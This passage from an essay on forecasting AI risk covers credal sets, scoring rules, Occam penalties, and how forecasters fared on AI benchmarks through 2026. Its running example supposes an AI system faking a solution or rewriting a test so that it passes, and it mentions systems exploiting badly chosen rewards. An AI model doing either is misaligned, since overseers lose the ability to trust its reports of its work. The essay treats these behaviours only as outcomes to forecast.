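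Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that policymakers ask experts about this kind of ignorance directly. In his example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what he calls your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judges only by the sides she has seen would give a probability of 1/3. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 25% might have a Belief and a Plausibility of 25% each, or a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

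An expert who gives a wide range of probabilities comes close to a vacuous set, which rules nothing out and so gives a policymaker little help. The results also depend heavily on how analysts interpret and combine the answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If it represents certainty of no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming.

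### Whether decisions require a number

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends single probabilities. He gives a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to one biased in an unknown direction, because he thinks a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. People who want to know how much thought went into a number can ask. People who refuse to give a number have to fall back on words like "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%, and people plan differently for each.

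A single distribution can express some of the difference in knowledge. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, while one who thinks every possible bias is equally likely gives it 1/11. Supporters of credal sets would still ask the second forecaster to justify the equal weights.

A related argument is that decisions reveal probabilities whether or not people state them. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to prevent a possible loss of $100 billion. If it cares only about the average result, it should spend the money when the chance of the loss is above 1%. If it declines, it acts as if the chance were 1% or lower, even if its officials say that nobody can know the chance.

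But the decision shows only whether the government puts the probability above or below 1%. If its credal set runs from 2% to 20%, spending is the better choice under every distribution in the set, so the government doesn't need to choose among them. If the set runs from 0.1% to 20%, the better choice depends on the distribution, and the government needs a further rule. One option is to compare possible mistakes. Spending would waste $0.9 billion on average if the lowest figure is right, while not spending would cost a net $19 billion on average if the highest is right. A more cautious rule is to consider only the worst distribution in the set. With a vacuous set, the government would then have to pay almost $100 billion to avoid the loss, and the same reasoning would apply to any other disaster someone could imagine. The argument from decisions therefore shows that a vacuous credal set is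 a poor guide to action, but it does not refute credal sets in general.

Deep uncertainty also does not imply that a danger is small. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander gives the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not justify concluding that the starship is safe. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a probability of 1% would not help, because the items need not be equally likely.

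The same objection applies to Alexander's advice to give 50% to a statement about which one knows nothing, such as "bloxors are greeblic". Suppose someone learns only that bloxors are exactly one of greeblic, mavic or tovic. She cannot give 50% to each, so her answer depends on how many alternatives she has heard of. A range from 0 to 1 avoids this difficulty, though it gives her no information about bloxors. Alexander's argument is stronger for AI because, as he points out, people are not totally ignorant about it. They know, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

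Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that credal sets face the same worry about arbitrariness that led people to adopt them. Someone who can't say why their credence should be 12% and not 13% may find it just as hard to say why their range should end at 20% and not 21%. Carr instead proposes being uncertain about what one ought to believe, which she considers a kind of precise view.

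### Why no single score rewards an honest range

The log score rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting an exact probability. Someone whose belief is a range of probabilities would want a score that rewards her for honestly reporting the range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no continuous scoring rule that produces a single number can do this.

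They use the Brier score to show how some natural ways to score a range of probabilities fail. The Brier score counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast. If a rule penalizes a range only for the end closer to the result, a forecaster who always announces 0 to 1 never receives a penalty. If the rule adds a penalty for the width of the range, a forecast of 25% to 75% receives 9/16 whatever happens, while a forecast of exactly 50% receives 1/4. Someone who honestly believes the range would therefore score better by reporting 50%. Penalizing the lower and upper ends separately has a similar result, with a penalty of 2 for the range from 0 to 1 and only 1.5 for exactly 50%.

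Schoenfield gives a proof that makes the reason easier to see. On a yes-or-no question, a score comes down to two penalties, one if the answer is yes and one if it is no. As an exact forecast moves from 0% to 100%, its penalty for yes falls continuously from the worst possible to the best. Whatever penalty for yes a range receives, some exact forecast must therefore receive the same one. That leaves the penalty for no:

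- If the range has the higher penalty for no, nobody has a reason to announce the range, because the exact forecast is never worse and sometimes better.
- If the exact forecast has the higher penalty, nobody has a reason to announce it, including people who believe it.
- If the penalties are equal, the score cannot distinguish the two forecasts.

Schoenfield concludes that if accuracy is all that matters, nobody can be rationally required to hold a credal set about the mystery coin, because some exact credence will be at least as accurate however the coin lands. This is a problem for Joyce, who thinks that accuracy is the basic aim of belief and that the mystery coin calls for a set. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler suggest dropping another of his assumptions, that a rational person must regard only her own credences as rational. Others could accept that respecting the evidence sometimes requires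 more of people than being accurate does.

There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. Seidenfeld and colleagues found a pair of scores that works for a forecaster who judges her options by the worst case. One score rewards an honest lower limit and the other an honest upper limit. The second counts only when forecasts tie on the first, because adding the two would bring back the problem. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) have the user of the forecast share his plans with the forecaster. He might average the distributions or prepare for the worst one, and he tells her how likely he is to use each method. A score that picks the method at random with those probabilities rewards an honest range, but it depends on the user's plans as well as on the forecast and the result.

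In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the ordinary scores but ask for more than one answer. If a forecaster lists every exact forecast that is best according to some distribution in her set, the list reproduces the set. If she instead gives the one forecast with the best worst case under the Brier score, she will answer 50% whenever her range includes it. A forecaster with a range of 20% to 60% would then give the same answer as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%.

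An AI risk model that uses a credal set is harder to compare with other models because it has a log score for each distribution in the set instead of a single score. The evidence may favour the model under some of these distributions and a competing model under others. Nobody can use a single score to reward a forecaster for admitting the right amount of ignorance, or to detect when she has widened her range to be safe.

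She can still be proved wrong, as long as her range excludes something. Suppose she gives each of the next hundred trials a probability of success between 58% and 75%, and only twenty succeed. Even the most favourable figure in her range, 58%, scores about 44 bits worse than a rival's forecast of 20%. A vacuous set would include a distribution that fits the twenty successes perfectly, but its holder could pick it out only after seeing them, as Martin does.

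## Whether the Occam penalty treats uncertain and empty models correctly

Bayesians answer the charge of emptiness with the log score, which penalises models that spread their probability too widely. This would be unfair to Ruth if the behaviour she forecasts is hard to predict, and too lenient on Martin if he could avoid the penalty. The mathematics largely removes the worry about Ruth, but Martin avoids the penalty unless someone makes him add up his probabilities.

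### The two parts of a model's average loss

Suppose a test has several possible results. Write *p* for the true probability of a result and *q* for the probability that a model gives it. When the result occurs, the model loses log(1/*q*) bits. Since 1/*q* equals 1/*p* multiplied by *p*/*q*, its average loss splits into two sums over all the possible results:

average loss = sum of p × log(1/q)

= sum of p × log(1/p) + sum of p × log(p/q)

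= entropy + KL divergence

The entropy does not contain *q*, so it is the same for every model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the number of bits per test that a model loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

The divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of a number is at most the number minus one, so ln(*q*/*p*) is at most *q*/*p* − 1. Multiplying both sides by *p* and adding over all possible results shows that the sum of *p* × ln(*q*/*p*) is at most the sum of the *q*s minus the sum of the *p*s. The *p*s add up to 1 and the *q*s to no more than 1, so this difference is at most zero. The divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*q*/*p*) with its sign reversed and converted to bits, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if the model gives every result its true probability. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities add up to no more than 100%,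 but Martin's add up to more.

When someone compares two models on the same tests, the entropy cancels. An outsider who sees only the total losses can't separate the entropy in Ruth's loss from the error, but the gap between her total and a rival's still estimates the difference between their divergences. So on average, no rival beats a model with the true probabilities, however spread out those probabilities are. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that if the tests are independent, then by the law of large numbers the model with the lower average loss will almost certainly end up with the lower total, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of tests.

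The result does not depend on the log score. According to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), every proper scoring rule has its own entropy and divergence. For the log score, these are Shannon entropy and KL divergence, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) sets out.

### A test with four possible results

Suppose Ruth's impossible programming task has a fourth possible result, in which the system rewrites the test so that it passes. She now gives 40% to admitting failure, 30% to asking for help, 20% to faking a solution and 10% to rewriting the test. A uniform model gives each result 25%. A bold model gives 85% to admitting failure and 5% to each of the others.

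| Model | Probabilities | Average loss if Ruth's model is true | Average loss if the bold model is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.85 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Uniform | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Bold | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 2.69 bits | 0.85 bits |

If Ruth's probabilities are the true ones, her expected loss is just the entropy, 1.85 bits per test. She beats the uniform model by 0.15 bits per test and the bold one by 0.84. Over 20 tests, that comes to about 3 bits and 17 bits, or odds of roughly 8 to 1 and 115,000 to 1 in her favor. The bold model does worse than the uniform one, which gives every outcome the same probability. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* calls confident error like this "anti-knowledge" and ranks it below ignorance.

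If the bold model is true, the entropy is only 0.85 bits. Ruth then loses to the bold model by 0.65 bits per test, or about 13 bits over 20 tests, and the uniform model loses by 1.15 bits per test, or about 23 bits. Both should lose, because the system's behaviour was fairly predictable and they failed to predict it.

The uniform model always loses exactly 2 bits, so its penalty depends on how predictable the results were. If the four results were equally likely, its penalty would be zero. It can also beat a bold model without containing any information about AI. Here it does so by 0.69 bits per test when Ruth is right, but this shows only that the bold model is bad.

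An uncertain risk model can still score badly, even if its forecast is as spread out as the actual outcomes, because it may put the probability in the wrong places. Suppose someone gives 10% to admitting failure, 20% to asking for help, 30% to faking a solution and 40% to rewriting the test. This forecast has the same entropy as Ruth's, but if Ruth is right, it scores worse than hers by an average of 0.66 bits per test, more than four times the uniform model's shortfall.

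Ruth's probabilities are also the best only for someone with the same information. Suppose half of the tasks include a warning that people will check the work. With the warning, the system's probabilities for the four results are 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Without it, they are 10%, 40%, 35% and 15%. These average out to Ruth's figures, so she is right about the tasks as a whole. But a forecaster who notices whether the warning is present loses only 1.53 bits on average, beating Ruth by 0.32 bits per test. The penalty is again correct, because Ruth missed information she could have used. If no rival has noticed the warning, however, nobody can tell from her score that she missed anything.

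### How often luck favours the wrong model

These results are averages, and a single test often favours the wrong model. If Ruth's probabilities are true, the bold model beats hers in the 40% of tests where the system admits failure, and the uniform model beats hers in the 30% where the system fakes a solution or rewrites the test. After 20 tests, the bold model has about a 1% chance of being ahead of hers, but the uniform model still has about a 13% chance. It takes roughly 90 tests to reduce the uniform model's chance to about 1%.

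Smaller differences take far more tests to detect. Suppose a rival agrees with Ruth on asking for help and faking a solution, but gives 35% to admitting failure and 15% to rewriting the test. His divergence is about 0.019 bits per test, and an observer would need about 800 tests to have a 99% chance of seeing Ruth ahead. A few dozen results can hardly settle whether systems rewrite their tests 10% or 15% of the time, a difference that may matter a great deal to people worried about AI.

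Large errors in the wrong direction are rare, though. If Ruth has the true probabilities, the chance that a rival finishes a series of tests at least *k* bits ahead of her is at most 1 in 2^*k*, however long the series. This is because the rival's likelihood divided by hers averages at most 1, so it can reach 1,000 at most one time in a thousand. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a version for fair coins, in which someone who must choose a compression method before seeing the results has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) uses the same kind of guarantee to turn a difference between two models' scores into a statistical test.

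The guarantee covers a single rival chosen in advance. If a thousand people publish different models beforehand, one of them may well finish 10 bits ahead of Ruth by luck.

In practice, every model being compared may be wrong. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* calculates how often the evidence then strongly favours the model that is further from the truth, as measured by KL divergence. This error becomes less likely as the number of observations grows and as the gap between the two models' divergences widens. The evidence therefore tends to favour the better of two wrong models, but if they are about equally wrong, it may take a very large number of observations to do so.

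The tests counted also have to be independent. Suppose the system always gives the same response to the same task, and testers run one task 20 times. The 20 runs amount to a single observation, so if the system admits failure, the bold model gains only 1.09 bits on Ruth's. An observer who treats the runs as independent will credit the bold model with nearly 22 bits, or odds of more than 3 million to 1.

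*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a post on the debate over Yudkowsky's models of AI, warns of a less obvious form of this mistake. GPT-4 may have surprised someone because training it on human feedback controlled its behaviour better than they expected. Once they have counted that surprise against their theory, later papers showing that other techniques also control such systems should usually add little evidence against it. Most theories that allow for the first success also predict the rest, so an optimist can't count each paper as independent evidence. Nor can a pessimist count each report of a system exploiting the same kind of badly chosen reward as independent evidence.

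### What it costs not to know which theory is right

A person can think an AI system's behaviour is quite predictable without knowing what the system will do. Suppose someone considers eight sharp theories about the four-result test. Four of them give 85% to one result and 5% to each of the others, with a different favourite in each theory. The other four do the same with 97% and 1%. She thinks all eight are equally likely, so her forecast for the first test is their average, which is 25% for every result. Someone using the uniform model would make the same forecast.

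The system then admits failure. She becomes much more confident in the two theories that favoured this result, and her probability for the same result on the next test is 84%. Under the uniform model, it is still 25%.

Suppose the correct theory is the one that assigns an 85% probability to admitting failure, and that in 20 tests the system admits failure 17 times and does each of the three other things once. The correct theory scores −17.0 bits and the uniform model scores −40. The person who started with eight theories scores −19.8, so not knowing which was correct lowered her score by less than 3 bits.

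Her loss can't exceed 3 bits however long the tests continue. The likelihood of her mixture is the average of eight likelihoods. Since likelihoods are never negative, the average is at least one eighth of any one of them, and a factor of eight corresponds to 3 bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the general rule that a mixture of *M* equally weighted models loses at most log *M* bits in total to the best of them. That is about 10 bits for a thousand theories and about 20 for a million. The uniform model has no such limit, because it loses another 1.15 bits per test on average.

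The weights matter when they are unequal. If she had given the correct theory a weight of one in a thousand, she could have lost up to 10 bits. Llorente and colleagues point out that, depending on the weights, a hypothesis's overall likelihood can fall anywhere between the likelihoods under its worst and best settings. She therefore has to choose the weights before seeing the results.

Some theories have a quantity that can take any value, which amounts to an infinite number of models. The loss from having to learn that value has no fixed limit, but it grows very slowly. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* puts it at about half the logarithm of the number of observations for each adjustable quantity, plus a constant. If the earlier bent coin keeps landing heads nine times in ten, the forecaster who had to learn its bend will have lost only about 7.1 bits after ten thousand flips,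 and 10.4 after a million, compared with one who knew the bend from the start. Someone who says 50% every time will have lost more than 5,000 bits after ten thousand flips.

So the log score distinguishes a model that can learn from an uninformative one, but only over repeated tests of the same thing. Suppose that every new AI system behaves predictably in its own way, and that what one system does reveals nothing about the next. The person with eight theories must then start again with each system and can lose up to 3 bits each time. If testers give each system only one test, she will forecast 25% for every result, as the uniform model does. No one could do better from the past results alone. An outsider would need at least a second test of the same system to see that she can learn.

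The limit of 3 bits also assumes that the correct theory is among the eight. If it isn't, her loss is still within 3 bits of the best listed theory's loss, but that theory may be poor.

### Making an elastic theory pay

Martin still says, after each test, that his theory of deceptive AI made the result 90% likely. He would say this about any of the four possible results, so his probabilities add up to 360%. If nobody objects, he scores −0.15 bits per test, or about −3 bits over 20 tests. Ruth averages −37 bits when she has the true probabilities. Martin would seem to have outscored the true probabilities by more than ten billion to one, which is almost impossible for a genuine forecast.

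The remedy is to normalise his claims by dividing each by their total. Dividing 90% by 3.6 gives 25%, so his theory becomes the uniform model. He then scores −40 over 20 tests and loses to Ruth by about 3 bits on average. If the bold model is true instead, he loses to it by about 23 bits.

Statisticians use the same method on theories that adapt to the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe it as perhaps the most fundamental way to turn a family of models into a single forecast. For each possible set of data, the method takes the likelihood from the best-fitting model in the family. These likelihoods add up to more than 1 if the family contains models that disagree, so the method divides each by the total. The logarithm of the total measures the family's complexity, which is zero for a single model such as Ruth's and grows as the family expands.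 Grünwald and Roos let a model's probabilities add up to less than 1, but not more.

Normalising is also as lenient as any fair method can be. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that the normalised forecast falls short of the best-fitting member by the same number of bits whatever happens, and that every other forecast falls short by more in at least one case. So Martin could not reduce his largest possible shortfall by dividing his 100% differently.

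An elastic theory may have some content. Suppose Martin would claim 90% for admitting failure, 90% for faking a solution and 90% for rewriting the test, but only 30% for asking for help. These add up to 300%, so dividing each by three gives probabilities of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. He has therefore predicted that the system will seldom ask for help. If Ruth is right that it does so 30% of the time, he loses to her by 0.37 bits per test, which is more than the uniform model loses.

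Normalising is difficult because it requires knowing what Martin would have said about results that never occurred. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* concedes that it might take a superhuman intelligence to work out all the verdicts a vague theorist would give and turn them into probabilities.

The psychologist Fischhoff (2003) did something similar in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. He gave 100 students in Jerusalem a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He didn't tell one group of 20 how the war ended, and he told each of the other four groups that a different one of four outcomes had occurred. He then asked all the students to judge from the account how likely each outcome had been, with their probabilities adding up to 100%.

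| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome occurred | Previous column after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 33.5% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 22.5% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 28.1% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 15.8% |
| Total | 99.7% | 170.6% | 100% |

Each group's answers added up to about 100%, so the problem appears only when the four groups are compared. Each group thought the outcome it had heard about was more predictable. Dividing the probabilities the groups gave those outcomes by their total brings the figures close to those of the students who had not been told an outcome. The correction worked less well for a 1967 near-riot in Atlanta, where the total was 161%. It gave 32% to an outcome that the uninformed group had put at 44%.

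Fischhoff accepted that people can learn something from hearing an outcome, which justifies part of the increase. But when he asked other students to answer as if they had not been told the outcome, they overestimated what they would have known. These students had no theory to defend, so sincere people can produce elastic probabilities without noticing. A theorist's memory of what he would have predicted is therefore a poor substitute for a dated forecast.

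### Models that share their predictions

The log score can't distinguish between two models that give the same probabilities to everything observed. Suppose Ruth thinks a superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, and her sister thinks the chance is 1%. Both give 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the four possible results of the behavioural test. Their scores will be equal after any number of tests, so the tests don't change the odds between their views of superintelligence.

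This is the correct treatment. Beating the uniform model does not support Ruth's 90%, because her sister beat it by the same amount.

### When every model on the list is bad

As Mattei warned, the winner of a Bayesian comparison may still be a very poor model. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* shows this with an example that applies easily to AI. Suppose one theory puts an AI system's chance of cheating in each test at 1%, and another puts it somewhere below 1%, with every value equally likely. The system then cheats in all 20 tests. The evidence favours the 1% theory by 21 to 1, although it scores about −133 bits, compared with −20 for a forecast of 50%. The odds would be the same if both theories used another figure in place of 1%.

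A Bayesian comparison also does not reliably reveal that a better model is missing. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* reports a test of this with computer models of how brain cells connect. The researchers generated data from one model and then removed it from the list of candidates. The probability gathered on one or two models that resembled the missing one, rather than spreading evenly over the remaining models as one might hope. Almost all the models that ended with no probability were very unlike the missing one, so the comparison was still useful for ruling models out.

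A model can be partially checked without comparing it to another model. The entropy of its forecast is the average loss it should have if the forecast is right. For the bold model, this is 0.85 bits per test, or 17 bits over 20 tests. If Ruth's probabilities are true, the bold model will lose about 54 bits, and its supporters should realise that something is wrong even if they have never heard of Ruth. The uniform model's forecast has an entropy of 2 bits per test, and the model always loses exactly that, so this check can reveal overconfidence but not that a model is empty.

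None of these calculations can be applied to a theory without likelihoods. If Martin declines to give any probabilities, even after the fact, there is nothing to normalise.

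## Whether calibrated near-term uncertainty is a fault

Ruth gives probabilities, so evidence can count for or against her, but a critic can still object that she ought to know more. In the ten-question quiz from *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but loses 10 bits. An overconfident person who says 90% every time and gets two wrong loses only 7.9 bits.

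### Reliability and resolution

Meteorologists explain such results by splitting a forecaster's loss into parts:

loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the loss from stating the overall frequency of "yes" every time. Resolution is how much of that loss a forecaster avoids by separating the questions where "yes" is likely from those where it isn't. Reliability is the loss added when the forecaster's stated probabilities differ from the actual frequencies, so a low figure is good despite the name. Suppose the rival favoured "yes" on five questions and "no" on the other five, and made one mistake in each group. Half of the correct answers are then "yes", so the uncertainty is 1 bit per question.

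| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Says 90%, right eight times | 10 | 2.78 | 0.64 | 7.86 |
| Says 80%, right eight times | 10 | 2.78 | 0 | 7.22 |

The rival can remove the 0.64 bits by saying 80% whenever he feels 90% sure. In Yudkowsky's more extreme example, someone says "million-to-one" about a hundred answers and gets ten wrong. She loses about 199 bits, twice as many as a person who says 50% each time. But a listener who treats her "million-to-one" as "nine-to-one" loses only 47. No such adjustment can improve the 50% answers, because resolution requires evidence about the individual questions.

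The rival still loses 7.22 bits with his calibration corrected. It is impossible to tell from his record alone whether he missed something or nobody could have done better.

### What the available information allowed

Gneiting and colleagues want forecasts to be as sharp as calibration allows. They call a method sharp if its prediction intervals are shorter, on average, than those of a naive forecast based on the long-run climate. In their simulated weather, the ideal forecaster's 80% intervals are about 2.6 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are about 3.6, though both contain the outcome 80% of the time. The extra width is a fault because the climatological forecaster ignored the state of the atmosphere. If nobody could observe that state, the climatological forecast would be the best anyone could make.

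They also conjectured that if a forecaster passes strict enough calibration checks, her forecasts must be at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. If they are right, someone whose forecasts are narrower than her information supports will eventually fail a check.

People find this limit hard to accept. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes a 1966 experiment in which Tversky and Edwards asked participants to predict the color of each card in a random sequence, 70% blue and 30% red. Always guessing blue would have been right 70% of the time. Participants guessed blue on only about 70% of the cards, which gives an accuracy of 58%. When the researchers paid a nickel for each correct guess, the share of blue guesses rose only to about 76%. Someone who insists that Ruth name the one thing the next AI system will do is asking her to make a similar mistake, unless she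 has overlooked a pattern.

Ruth's uncertainty is therefore a fault only if the information available at the time supported a sharper forecast. The best evidence of that would be a rival forecaster who used the same information, made sharper forecasts and scored better over many questions. AI systems may make such rivals easier to find. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions about future events.

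Calibration is possible even when people know little. *The knowability of the future* covers about one million settled contracts, with time horizons from hours to years, from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. It reports that events with an implied probability of *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time, even early on, when traders had little information.

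### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including AI experts and superforecasters, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They estimated the risk of extinction and also made many short-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, so their logarithmic scoring losses were about 5.4 and 3.5 bits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also gives the probabilities for AI scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

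| Result | Domain experts | Loss in bits | Superforecasters | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 3.54 | 2.3% | 5.44 |
| MATH | 21.4% | 2.22 | 9.3% | 3.43 |
| MMLU | 25% | 2.00 | 7.2% | 3.80 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.20 | 20.1% | 2.31 |
| Total | | 8.96 | | 14.98 |

The experts finished 6 bits ahead, which would be odds of about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. But faster progress in language models probably explains all four, so the real evidence is weaker.

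If each result is treated as a yes-or-no question, a person who admitted complete ignorance by saying 50% every time would have lost 4 bits, fewer than either group. This would have been a bad policy for the tournament as a whole, because many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the person would have lost a full bit on each.

The forecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general habit of expecting little change does not explain why they underestimated AI.

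Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The evidence that the median beat the no-change formula was weak, and it did not beat the trend formula.

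### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

This could mean that people who disagree about extinction agree about the near future, as Ruth and her sister do. It could also mean that the organisers chose the wrong short-term questions, since a forecast of hydrogen prices has little to do with why anyone fears AI. (The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides to look for better questions.) In either case, superforecasters' short-run scores do not support their low estimates of extinction risk, and their mistake about the Olympiad does not refute those estimates.

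### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey is more detailed because some participants also stated how uncertain they were. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people in the field. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The survey therefore tests the forecasts of people who take AI catastrophe seriously.

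| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
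| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after writing its analysis, so the interval figure for that test may refer to the lower score.)

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% came close to the actual result because it pooled two groups whose errors ran in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that by the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. That forecast turned out about 30 percentage points too low, and the median forecast made after the announcement was about 10 points too high.

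Nobody outside OpenAI could be blamed for not knowing about o3. But the test was only a few weeks old, so forecasters had little reason to rule out a large jump in scores. Those who made forecasts after seeing the jump expected too much further improvement.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the seven. The organisers' starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants would have guessed too low even from the true figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple, to about $19 billion at most, and it grew by a factor of 4.8.

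People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. One reason may be that the two groups disagree about what a benchmark score means. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development, with Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who call the theory of doom unfalsifiable. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, but he need not expect slow progress on benchmarks, because he may think they reveal less about how close such AI is.

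Kokotajlo also took part, and according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he came 41st of 413 overall and 8th of the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. He made good short-term forecasts despite his pessimism, though many people with other views also did well.

### Experts and the events of 2026

Surveys of AI researchers have repeatedly produced earlier dates for human-level AI, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the results depend on how organisers word the questions and whom they ask. One remedy is to survey the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who have answered regular surveys since June 2025. On questions that let the experts express uncertainty, about half of the variation in the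 answers came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among them.

Most of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had joined the panel and was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

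Forecasts over a much shorter period also proved too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

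Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, his estimate of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 gets a penalty of 3.8 bits. The panel's 60% would get a penalty of only 0.7 bits, but a deadline of 2040 is lenient, since an expert who expected the result in 2039 could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2026.

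Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 with ranges. In January, she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, she thought her median was clearly too low, as she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She also expected the three companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $110 billion in December, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July, while superforecasters had expected the two to reach $90 billion by the end of the year.

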